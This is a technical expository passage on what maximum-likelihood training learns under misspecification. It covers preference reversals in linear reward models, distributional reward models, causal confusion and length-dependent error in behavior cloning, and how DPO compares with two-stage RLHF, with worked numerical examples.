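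More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable bounds on the parameters. Their constructions need more responses for larger models, from four for a linear reward to 32 for a polynomial of degree five. A model flexible enough to score every response in the data independently would avoid the problem on those responses.

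Converting votes to majority labels does not help either. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs a linear reward and uses only the majority's choice in each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a different rule that takes responses in Copeland order but never contradicts a unanimous preference. It assumes that each annotator's ranking could come from some linear reward.

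Another option is to change which responses are compared. Under suitable assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimous preferences, even for unseen pairs, if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The example does not meet this condition, because most of its comparisons involve large differences in which helpfulness rises as harmlessness falls. Even when the comparisons meet this idealized condition, the fitted ranking can contradict the majority.

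In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often such reversals occur in a public dataset where each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted linear rewards to fixed text features for 2,000 statements at a time. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which directly penalizes reversals, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%.

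A linear reward could therefore have matched nearly all of these preferences, but maximum likelihood selected one that did not. Some of the majority reversals may come from the Borda count, which can reverse a majority preference even when the scores are unconstrained. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting. They also kept the features fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network.

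### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each response, to show where annotators disagree. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training still maximizes the likelihood of the choices. If a's mean is 2 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 99.8% of the time. If a's standard deviation is 2, it wins only 83%. The second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

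They tested the idea on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, one asking for the more helpful response and the other for the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which instructions applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instructions. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters as reward models, which score responses. They checked whether each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one for 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to do something harmful.

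| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
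| Ten scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores penalizes those that annotators disagree about. With the ten-score version, this nearly halved how often the model preferred harmful responses compared with a single score, but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The normal version's improvement was only about nine of the 187 prompts, which could be chance. The models also detected the mixture of instructions. In the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

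These results concern only reward models, since the researchers did not train a chatbot against them. The formula also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, even though one annotator judges both responses. Comparisons alone cannot always determine the distribution of utilities, however the network represents it, as in the case of the populations that split evenly between A and B.

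Later researchers have tried other ways to represent disagreement, several of which Halpern and colleagues survey. Some group annotators by demographics or by their choices and train a reward model for each group. Others train a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's vote shares, without assigning anyone to a group. Personalized models infer a few numbers about each user from a handful of comparisons and use them to adjust the reward. Under certain conditions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can reveal how preferences vary across the population, which would let developers choose how to weigh them. Personalization avoids some of the averaging, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their beliefs.

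## What does imitation by likelihood learn when the learner cannot match the demonstrator?

Behavior cloning needs only a record of what a demonstrator does, not comparisons between responses. The demonstrator may be a person or a stronger model, and the learner often cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from robotics. A self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver sees at an intersection, and a humanoid robot's joints differ from those of the person it copies. For language models, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model to copy a larger one.

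### Covering everything the demonstrator did

Suppose a driver's steering angle has a standard deviation of 3 degrees on open road and 0.1 degrees on a narrow bridge. A learner can match the average angle in both places but must use the same standard deviation for both. If 90% of the data come from open road, the best-fitting variance is the weighted average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 8.1. The learner's standard deviation is therefore about 2.8 degrees, which on the bridge is about 28 times the driver's.

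Minimizing reverse KL would instead give a standard deviation of 0.31 degrees. The clone would then steer unusually steadily on open road and come much closer to the driver's precision on the bridge. Maximum likelihood doesn't produce this narrow setting because it would give almost no probability to the driver's ordinary open-road steering, a loss of 43 nats per observation. Using the wide setting on the bridge loses only 2.8 nats. Maximum likelihood favors covering the data, as it did when it stretched one bell curve over two peaks, and here the excess probability falls on actions that could send a car off a bridge.

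A learner that lacks some of the demonstrator's information also spreads its probability, like the network trained on medical records without the examination results. Suppose a police officer at an intersection waves cars through 70% of the time and holds them 30% of the time. The demonstrator obeys the officer, but the clone can't see the gesture. The best-fitting clone drives on 70% of the time whatever the officer signals, so it drives into held traffic on 21% of its arrivals and waits needlessly on another 21%. If a needless wait carries a penalty of 1 and driving on against the signal carries a penalty of 100, the clone's average penalty is 21.2. Always waiting would average 0.7, but maximum likelihood rules it out because it gives probability zero to driving on, which the demonstrator did 70% of the time.

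The same problem arises in text when the writer has information the model lacks. Suppose an expert writes answers that contain dates, and the model can only narrow each date down to 20 equally likely years. The best-fitting model produces one of those years as fluently as the expert would, and it is right 5% of the time. If the expert never wrote "I don't know", any probability the model assigned to that reply would lower the likelihood.

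### When more information makes the clone worse

Now suppose the officer's two signals are equally common and the signal changes in 10% of seconds. The developers still can't supply the gesture, but they give the clone the car's previous action as an input. This input is useful in the demonstrations because the driver could see the officer, so if the car was waiting a second ago, the officer is probably still holding traffic. A clone without this input can only guess, with a loss of 0.69 nats per second. The best-fitting clone with it repeats the previous action 90% of the time, which lowers the loss to 0.33.

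When a clone drives, the previous action is its own and carries no information about the officer. Both clones obey the signal half the time, but the mistakes of the clone with the lower loss last 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for the other.

Researchers call this kind of failure causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on, and it drives worse than a network that can't see the dashboard and has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

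They tested the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they printed a symbol for the action on the screen. Clones trained without the symbol approached the demonstrator's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the clone trained with the symbol predicted unseen demonstrations better than the other clone but scored lower when it played.

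De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that saw the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations than one without them, 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, the model with history had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the model without history also traveled farther.

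Causal confusion can occur without misspecification. The network's input includes the pedestrians as well as the dashboard, so its model family may well contain the driver's real policy. If the light comes on exactly when the driver brakes, "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" fit the demonstrations equally well, and maximizing likelihood can produce either one. Misspecification makes the outcome worse. If the network recognizes pedestrians imperfectly, the light predicts braking better than what the network detects on the road, so maximum likelihood favors relying on the light.

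Most remedies use information that the demonstrations lack. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the system's initial state to find features that do not influence the expert, then hides those features from the learner. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no new data, but it assumes that the misleading input is the previous action.

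### Does the error grow with length?

A clone's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never met, where it is likely to make more mistakes. In the standard analysis of behavior cloning, the total loss can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps H. Many researchers took this as a reason to prefer methods that let the learner act during training.

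Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that this growth is avoidable when the family is realizable. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole sequences:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²

The sum runs over all possible sequences o. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no sequence in common. If the developers choose among |Π| policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum likelihood fit to n recorded sequences satisfies

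D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

The sequence length H does not appear in this bound. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner's expected total reward is also proven to fall short of the demonstrator's by at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where total rewards lie between 0 and R. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R for sequences of any length.

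Two facts explain the result. First, behavior cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood for whole sequences, just as next-token prediction is for whole documents. Second, until the learner first acts differently from the demonstrator, both have seen the same situations. The chance that they ever diverge is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so a small error on the demonstrator's sequences can't become a large one on the learner's.

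The guarantee depends on the number of policies not growing quickly with H, which is plausible for a network that uses the same weights at every step. If every step had its own parameters, log |Π| would grow in proportion to H. If the learner can earn up to 1 point per step, R equals H, and the shortfall grows linearly with H. For a demonstrator that acts at random, the error can also shrink more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

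Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning experts trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards rescaled for length, the clones' shortfall relative to the experts stayed the same or fell slightly as episodes got longer. Performance also depended little on length in simplified text-generation experiments, although those results were less clear.

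### How length can make likelihood choose the worse model

If the family is misspecified, the error can grow with length after all. Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a guarantee of the form

D²(fit, demonstrator) ≤ C × D²(best model in the family, demonstrator) + sampling error

where C is the approximation factor. In a realizable family the best model's error is zero, so C makes no difference. In a misspecified one, the best model's error can be at most ε² while log loss selects a model whose error is at least a constant times min(1, ε²H). With ε² = 0.0001 and sequences of 1,000 tokens, the fitted model's error can thus be on the order of 0.1. This happens with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

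Their construction is simple enough to work through with numbers. There are only two tokens, a and b, and every answer is 100 tokens long. Easy prompts make up 29.7% of the data, common prompts 69.3% and rare prompts 1%. The demonstrator answers easy and common prompts with 100 a's, and rare prompts with 100 b's. The family contains two models, and each of them makes one kind of mistake:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
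|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Chooses every token by coin flip on rare prompts | Begins with b 20% of the time on common prompts |
| Wrong answers | 1% | 13.9% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.020 | 0.146 |
| Average log loss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.155 |

Maximum likelihood selects Model 2, which gives a wrong answer 14 times as often as Model 1. Model 1's loss is 0.01 × 100 × log 2, because each of the 100 tokens in a rare answer adds log 2. Model 2's loss is 0.693 × log(1/0.8), because only the first token of a common answer adds anything. One wrong token makes an answer wrong, but log loss also penalizes every later token to which the model gives low probability. If the prompts were the same but the answers had 22 tokens or fewer, Model 1 would have the lower loss.

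If Model 1 gave b a probability of zero on rare prompts, its loss would be infinite however rare they were, and no finite approximation factor covers that case.

A family of two models is artificial, and a real network could often find a compromise that avoids most of both mistakes. But a small model trained on varied text could plausibly face the same trade-off. Long passages that it predicts badly have a large effect on the loss, even if they are rare and few users will ask for anything like them.

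### Limiting the damage

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, log loss achieves, up to a constant, an approximation factor of

H log W / δ

H is the number of tokens in a sequence. W is the largest ratio, over all models, contexts and tokens, between the demonstrator's probability for a token and the model's. If every model gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, W is at most a million and log W is at most 13.8. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, log W = 13.8 and δ = 0.1, the factor is 138,000. A squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if the best model's error is below about 0.000014. The bound grows only linearly with length, whereas a direct conversion from older results would give a factor of about W^H.

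The 1/δ comes from the chance of an unlucky sample. If we keep the two models but drop the easy prompts and make the rare ones 0.29% of the data, Model 1 now has the lower loss with unlimited data, 0.20 against 0.22. But a sample of 69 sequences has an 18% chance of containing at least one rare prompt. A single rare prompt adds 69 nats to Model 1's total loss, while the 68 common prompts add only 15 to Model 2's. Minimizing log loss on that sample therefore selects Model 2, which is wrong 20% of the time, over Model 1, which is wrong 0.29% of the time.

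Cross-validation removes this problem. The developers split part of the data into several groups, fit a model to each and use the remaining data to choose among the models. A rare prompt may spoil some of the fits but is unlikely to spoil all, so the approximation factor falls to about H log W.

In distillation, developers can often look up the probability that the teacher gave to each recorded token. Rohatgi and colleagues propose to use it by maximizing the sum of

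log[(1 − λ) × student's probability + λ × teacher's probability]

over all tokens, with a tiny λ of 1/(H²n). Each token can then add at most log(1/λ) to the student's loss beyond the teacher's own. This makes W irrelevant, though the approximation factor still grows with H. Suppose rare prompts are one in 100,000, and Model 1 gives the right tokens there a probability of zero. With a million training sequences, λ is 10⁻¹⁰ and the penalty is at most 23 nats per token. Model 1's average loss is then 0.023 instead of infinite. Model 2's is still 0.22, so the smoothed objective selects Model 1.

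Smoothing whole sequences works even better. The learner maximizes the log of the average of the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the entire sequence, so a sequence adds at most log 2 to the loss, however many tokens go wrong. In the original table, Model 1's loss becomes 0.007 and Model 2's becomes 0.073. The approximation factor is then a constant independent of H. But the objective is no longer a sum over tokens, and Rohatgi and colleagues expect it to be somewhat impractical.

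### The ρ-estimator

A method from statistics achieves a constant factor without the teacher's probabilities. Baraud, Birgé and colleagues developed the ρ-estimator, which compares models in pairs. For each recorded sequence o, it computes the ratio t = P(o)/Q(o) of the probabilities under two models P and Q, and converts it into the score

τ(t) = (1 − √t)/(1 + √t)

The score is 0 if the models give the sequence equal probability, and it approaches −1 if P gives it far more and 1 if P gives it far less. The estimator adds the scores over all the data and picks the model whose highest total against any other model is lowest. Because every score lies between −1 and 1, one sequence has a limited effect on the result, however improbable a model makes it.

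In the example, comparing Model 1 with Model 2 gives a score of −0.056 on each common prompt and almost 1 on each rare one. The average is 0.693 × (−0.056) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.029, which is negative, so the estimator selects Model 1. Under log loss, each rare prompt added a penalty of 69 nats, which was enough to select Model 2 instead.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator's error is at most a constant times the best model's error, plus a sampling error about as small as that of log loss in a realizable family. The constant in their proof is 68, so the guarantee is not tight for short sequences. Computation is the larger obstacle, because the estimator needs the probability of each whole sequence and a search over pairs of models, which is infeasible when the models are all possible settings of a large network. The estimator is easy to compute for a short list of models, and they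 use it that way to make the final choice in their cross-validation method.

| Training method | Approximation factor, up to constants | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H log W / δ | No model gives a demonstrated token a probability near zero |
| Log loss with cross-validation | H log W | The same |
| Log loss with each token smoothed | H log(Hn) / δ | The teacher's probabilities |
| Log loss with whole sequences smoothed | Constant | The teacher's probabilities and a difficult optimization |
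| ρ-estimator | Constant | A search over pairs of models |

### Can another token-by-token loss do better?

Every practical method in the table has a factor that grows with H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that fit one step at a time. Their result holds even if the learner, when choosing its predictor for step h, knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities for that step and every earlier one.

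The proof uses a guessing game. The demonstrator ignores the prompt and always writes the same secret string of H zeros and ones. The prompt is a random string of the same length. At each step, the learner guesses the whole secret string and writes the next digit of its guess. If the prompt equals the guess, or the digits written so far contradict the guess, the learner writes an error symbol instead.

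The best policy guesses the secret string at every step and fails on only one prompt, the secret string itself. But a learner that works one step at a time chooses each guess without access to the later digits. Half the time, the next digit contradicts its latest guess and it has to switch. Each different guess adds a prompt on which it fails. With H = 20, the learner fails on about 10.5 prompts on average, against one for the best policy. In general, it fails on about H/2 times as many prompts as the best policy.

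This barrier probably matters less in practice than its name suggests. Of the roughly one million possible prompts in the example, the learner fails on about ten and the best policy fails on about one. The best policy's error is always 2⁻ᴴ, which is negligible for long sequences, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a larger misspecification can produce the same result. The class of methods also best suits models with separate parameters for each step, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every position. The two-model example doesn't have these weaknesses, but it applies only to ordinary log loss.

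No efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for a simplified language model, in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only the weights that turn them into token probabilities. Log loss is easy to optimize for these models, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation factor, or even one that grows like a power of log H. The assumption concerns random strings of bits, each labeled with whether a hidden subset of its bits has an odd or even sum. Finding the subset is thought to be extremely hard when a fraction of the labels are flipped at random.

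This result does not rule out a factor such as √H, and it does not apply if the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities. For vocabularies of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that predicts blocks of K tokens at once and lowers the factor to about H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but its running time rises steeply as the blocks get longer. They compare the blocks to tokenization, which also shortens sequences by merging characters.

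### Letting the learner act

A learner that can't match the demonstrator has to make some mistakes, and demonstrations alone often don't show which ones are serious. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore argue that a misspecified learner must try out actions in its environment.

One option is to ask the expert for corrections, as in DAgger, where the learner acts and the expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reaches. This would fix the clone that repeats its own previous action, because the expert's labels would no longer track that action. It would not help the clone that can't see the officer's gesture, because the labels would still be "drive on" 70% of the time and "wait" 30%, and the best fit would stay the same. Foster and colleagues prove that in realizable families with shared parameters, corrections cannot improve the worst-case dependence on length, but they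 note that misspecification might change this.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a form of inverse reinforcement learning instead. They train a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's, then use reinforcement learning to train the learner to get high scores from the classifier. In a simulator, the clone at the intersection would sometimes collide with crossing traffic, which never happens in the demonstrations. The classifier would give those runs low scores, so training would move the clone toward waiting.

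Trying things out can take a very long time. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues that, without further assumptions, a misspecified learner may need a number of trials or expert queries that grows exponentially with H. They avoid this by assuming that in the situations the demonstrator visits, the best available policy can improve on the current one almost as much as any conceivable action could. If ε_Π is the largest gap between the two improvements, the learner's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

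Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log|R|/n)

where ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and n is now the number of training rounds. More computation can shrink the second and third terms but not the first. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total reward is at most H, and the bound is useful only if ε_Π is well below 1.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues contrast this linear growth with compounding errors, which they attribute too broadly to all offline methods. Behavior cloning avoids compounding errors in realizable families, and the ρ-estimator, also offline, achieves a constant approximation factor in misspecified ones, though it is impractical to compute.

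The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, improves on an earlier one, FILTER, by changing where practice runs can start. FILTER saves time by starting them from situations in the demonstrations, but a misspecified learner may be unable to reach those situations or to continue from them as the demonstrator did. For example, a robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. GUITAR can instead start from situations recorded from a weaker policy that has the learner's own limitations.

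They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. When a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In a milder version, where a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the demonstrator's path, GUITAR learned faster than the others. It also sped up learning in tasks where the learner's limbs and joints differed from the demonstrator's, while behavior cloning consistently did poorly.

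GUITAR had a considerable advantage in these experiments because its starting points came from the best policy the learner could play. Developers who had such a policy would not need to train another, although Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also report tests with data from weaker policies. Their theory's assumption also does not account for whether a learner can recover from its mistakes. On a task like walking along a cliff edge, for example, no policy can recover after a fall.

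## What does DPO optimize when the policy cannot express the true reward?

Like behavior cloning, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on recorded data by maximum likelihood, but the data are comparisons between responses. DPO's equivalence to two-stage RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses.

### Where the derivation needs an unrestricted policy

DPO derives its implicit reward by taking the formula for the best policy π_r under a reward r and solving it for r. That step is valid only if the policy family contains π_r. Otherwise, the best available policy is the one closest to π_r in reverse KL, and its implicit reward is not r.

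*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. So even when the policy cannot express the true reward, DPO returns a policy that is optimal for some reward, though not necessarily for the one behind the judges' choices.

In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out which reward DPO optimizes when the policy cannot express the true one. They call an unrestricted policy tabular because it amounts to a table with one adjustable entry for each response to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all ten-token responses to a single prompt would have about 10⁴⁷ entries.

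Suppose the judges follow a Bradley-Terry model with true reward r*, and the data contain n(x, y, y′) comparisons of responses y and y′ to prompt x. Write p_r for the choice probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). With the judges' exact choice probabilities and perfect optimization, DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward r minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y′) × KL(p_r* || p_r)

among all the implicit rewards that available policies can express. The proof is the same as for a separate reward model. Gopalan and colleagues call this a reverse-KL projection, but the true choice probabilities come first, so it is forward KL, as in any maximum likelihood fit.

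As in other misspecified fits, the counts affect the result only if no available policy's implicit reward equals r*, up to a constant for each prompt. The misspecification here comes entirely from the policy, because the judges are perfectly consistent and a model with a separate free score for each response would fit all their choices.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

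(eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ, 1)

The reference policy has t = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. With β = 1 the implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, up to a constant. Each pair then calls for a different t:

- Response 1 is better than response 3 by 1, which requires t = 1.
- Response 1 is worse than response 2 by 1, which requires 2t = −1, so t = −0.5.
- Response 2 is better than response 3 by 2, which requires t = −2.

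No single t fits more than one pair, so the result depends on how often judges compare each pair. The last column of the table is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, which is the objective that two-stage RLHF maximizes.

| Comparisons in the data | t | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 with 3 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
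| 50 of 1 with 3, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| None (reference policy) | 0.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Only 1 with 2 | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Only 2 with 3 | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Direct optimization of the objective | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

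If judges compare only responses 1 and 3, DPO matches their choices exactly and makes the policy worse. Making response 1 more likely than response 3 requires a positive t, which lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three, from 33% to 9%. If judges also compare the other two pairs, equally often, the expected reward still falls below 1 when comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the total.

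The counts can also move the policy too far from the reference. When judges compare only 2 with 3, the policy has the highest expected reward in the table, but at β = 1 the extra reward doesn't justify the extra distance. Some datasets happen to give the right answer, t = −1, such as one with no comparisons of 1 with 3 and twice as many of 2 with 3 as of 1 with 2. But finding those proportions would require already knowing the rewards.

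Two-stage RLHF ends up near t = −1 if its reward model can score each response separately and judges compare enough pairs to connect all three responses. The table's first row doesn't meet the second condition, because no comparison involves response 2, so the data don't determine its score. The second row is a fairer test, because such a reward model recovers all three scores from its data, whereas DPO ends up below the reference policy.

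Two-stage RLHF with a correct reward never lowers the expected reward below the reference policy's. The reference policy has zero KL penalty, so the best policy's expected reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's expected reward. Since the penalty can't be negative, the best policy's expected reward must also be at least that high.

How worrying the example is depends on where the pairs come from. Gopalan and colleagues initially assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. Under that assumption, all pairs in the example would be equally common, and DPO would improve the policy. The failures require data that depart from the assumption, but such data are common in practice. Swamy and colleagues, for example, note that the human comparisons in a widely used summarization dataset come from a variety of policies.

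### Small steps from the reference policy

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and both methods become simple enough to compare with a formula. If the reference policy has parameters θ₀, moving to θ changes the log-probability of a response by approximately ∇log π(y|x) · (θ − θ₀), with the gradient taken at θ₀. The implicit reward is β times this change. With d parameters, the implicit rewards therefore form an approximately flat surface of at most d dimensions, while the space of all rewards has one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. In the example, the surface is the line of multiples of (1, −1, 0), and the true reward (1, 2, 0) is not on it, even after adding a constant. DPO projects the true reward onto this line, and the pair counts determine the resulting point.

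Two-stage RLHF also has to choose a point on this surface, but by a different rule. Let g be the gradient of the expected reward at θ₀, and let F be the Fisher information matrix of the reference policy, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities. For small steps, the objective changes by about

gᵀ(θ − θ₀) − (β/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

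θ = θ₀ + F⁻¹g/β

with a pseudo-inverse in place of F⁻¹ if F has no inverse. Researchers call this a natural gradient step. It follows the gradient of the reward but corrects for the fact that some parameters change the policy much more than others.

In the example, g is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, so t = −0.5/β. With β = 10, the formula gives −0.050, and the exact optimum is −0.053. With β = 1, the formula gives −0.5, half the exact value, so it is inaccurate for larger changes in the policy.

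This formula doesn't depend on the pair counts, because the reward enters only through g, which averages over responses from the reference policy. DPO would take the same small step if both responses in every pair came independently from the reference policy and the reward differences were small. The KL divergence for each pair is then about one eighth of the squared error in its score difference, and the projection becomes a least-squares fit weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. If we shrink the rewards in the example to 0.1, 0.2 and 0 and keep β = 1, both the formula and DPO with equal counts give t = −0.05.

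### AuxDPO

Many different rewards have the same g, so RLHF takes the same small step for all of them. In the example, adding 5 to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 does not change g, because raising t makes one of them more likely and the other less likely by the same amount.

AuxDPO, the method Gopalan and colleagues propose, uses this freedom. It adds an adjustable offset δ to each response's implicit reward in the DPO loss, but allows only offsets that leave g unchanged. The offsets can then account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. In the example, the allowed offsets raise responses 1 and 2 equally relative to response 3, and

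(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

With t = −0.5 and an offset of 1.5 on the first two responses, the model fits every comparison exactly. The counts then no longer matter, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. In simulations with β = 1, AuxDPO found t = −0.5 and an expected reward of 1.20, both when all pairs were compared equally often and when responses 1 and 3 were compared 50 times and each other pair 5 times. The formula for small steps predicts this result, but the reward is still below the 1.42 from direct optimization.

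Gopalan and colleagues also tested the method on language models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on MMLU-Pro questions that were not in the test set. They also compared two variants of DPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that penalizes deviations from a fixed margin, and DPOP adds a penalty to help keep preferred responses likely.

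| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPO on UltraFeedback made the model worse in some subjects. Accuracy in law fell from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. In a separate test, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when training adjusted only the last layer or a small low-rank correction to it. This fits the theory, since restricting the trainable parameters makes misspecification worse.

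It is less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. The experiments include no two-stage RLHF run, so they can't show that AuxDPO moves the policy toward the RLHF solution. The large-scale implementation also differs from the theorem. It gives each comparison its own two offsets, which leave g unchanged only if the responses' gradients, weighted by the offsets, sum to zero. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets would satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation therefore enforces the condition only loosely, within each batch, and adds a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. AuxDPO also needs more memory than DPO, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with 29 GiB.

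### When does each method win?

Training a separate reward model isn't always better than DPO, because that model can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited comparisons from consistent judges and perfect optimization.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
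|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if both families express the same scores |

The paper's main example uses the same one-parameter policy as before, but responses 1 and 2 have the same positive reward and response 3 has a reward of 0. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push t up and comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down equally, so DPO stays at t = 0 regardless of β or how much better the first two responses are. When the positive reward is 1 and β = 0.1, DPO scores 0.67. Two-stage RLHF with a flexible reward model scores 0.89 by putting nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses.

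Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. If the reward model can produce only the scores t, −t and 0, it gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference. DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum, which splits the probability almost evenly between responses 1 and 2 and scores 0.96.

These two cases also show that misspecification harms two-stage RLHF even when its reward model is perfect. The restricted policy drops one of two equally good responses because it can't make both likely, as expected from a reverse KL projection. This is an instance of what Dymetman calls the misspecification gap.

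Gopalan and colleagues object that Shi and colleagues' example depends on a symmetric reward and only shows DPO failing to improve the starting policy. In their own example, DPO makes that policy worse.

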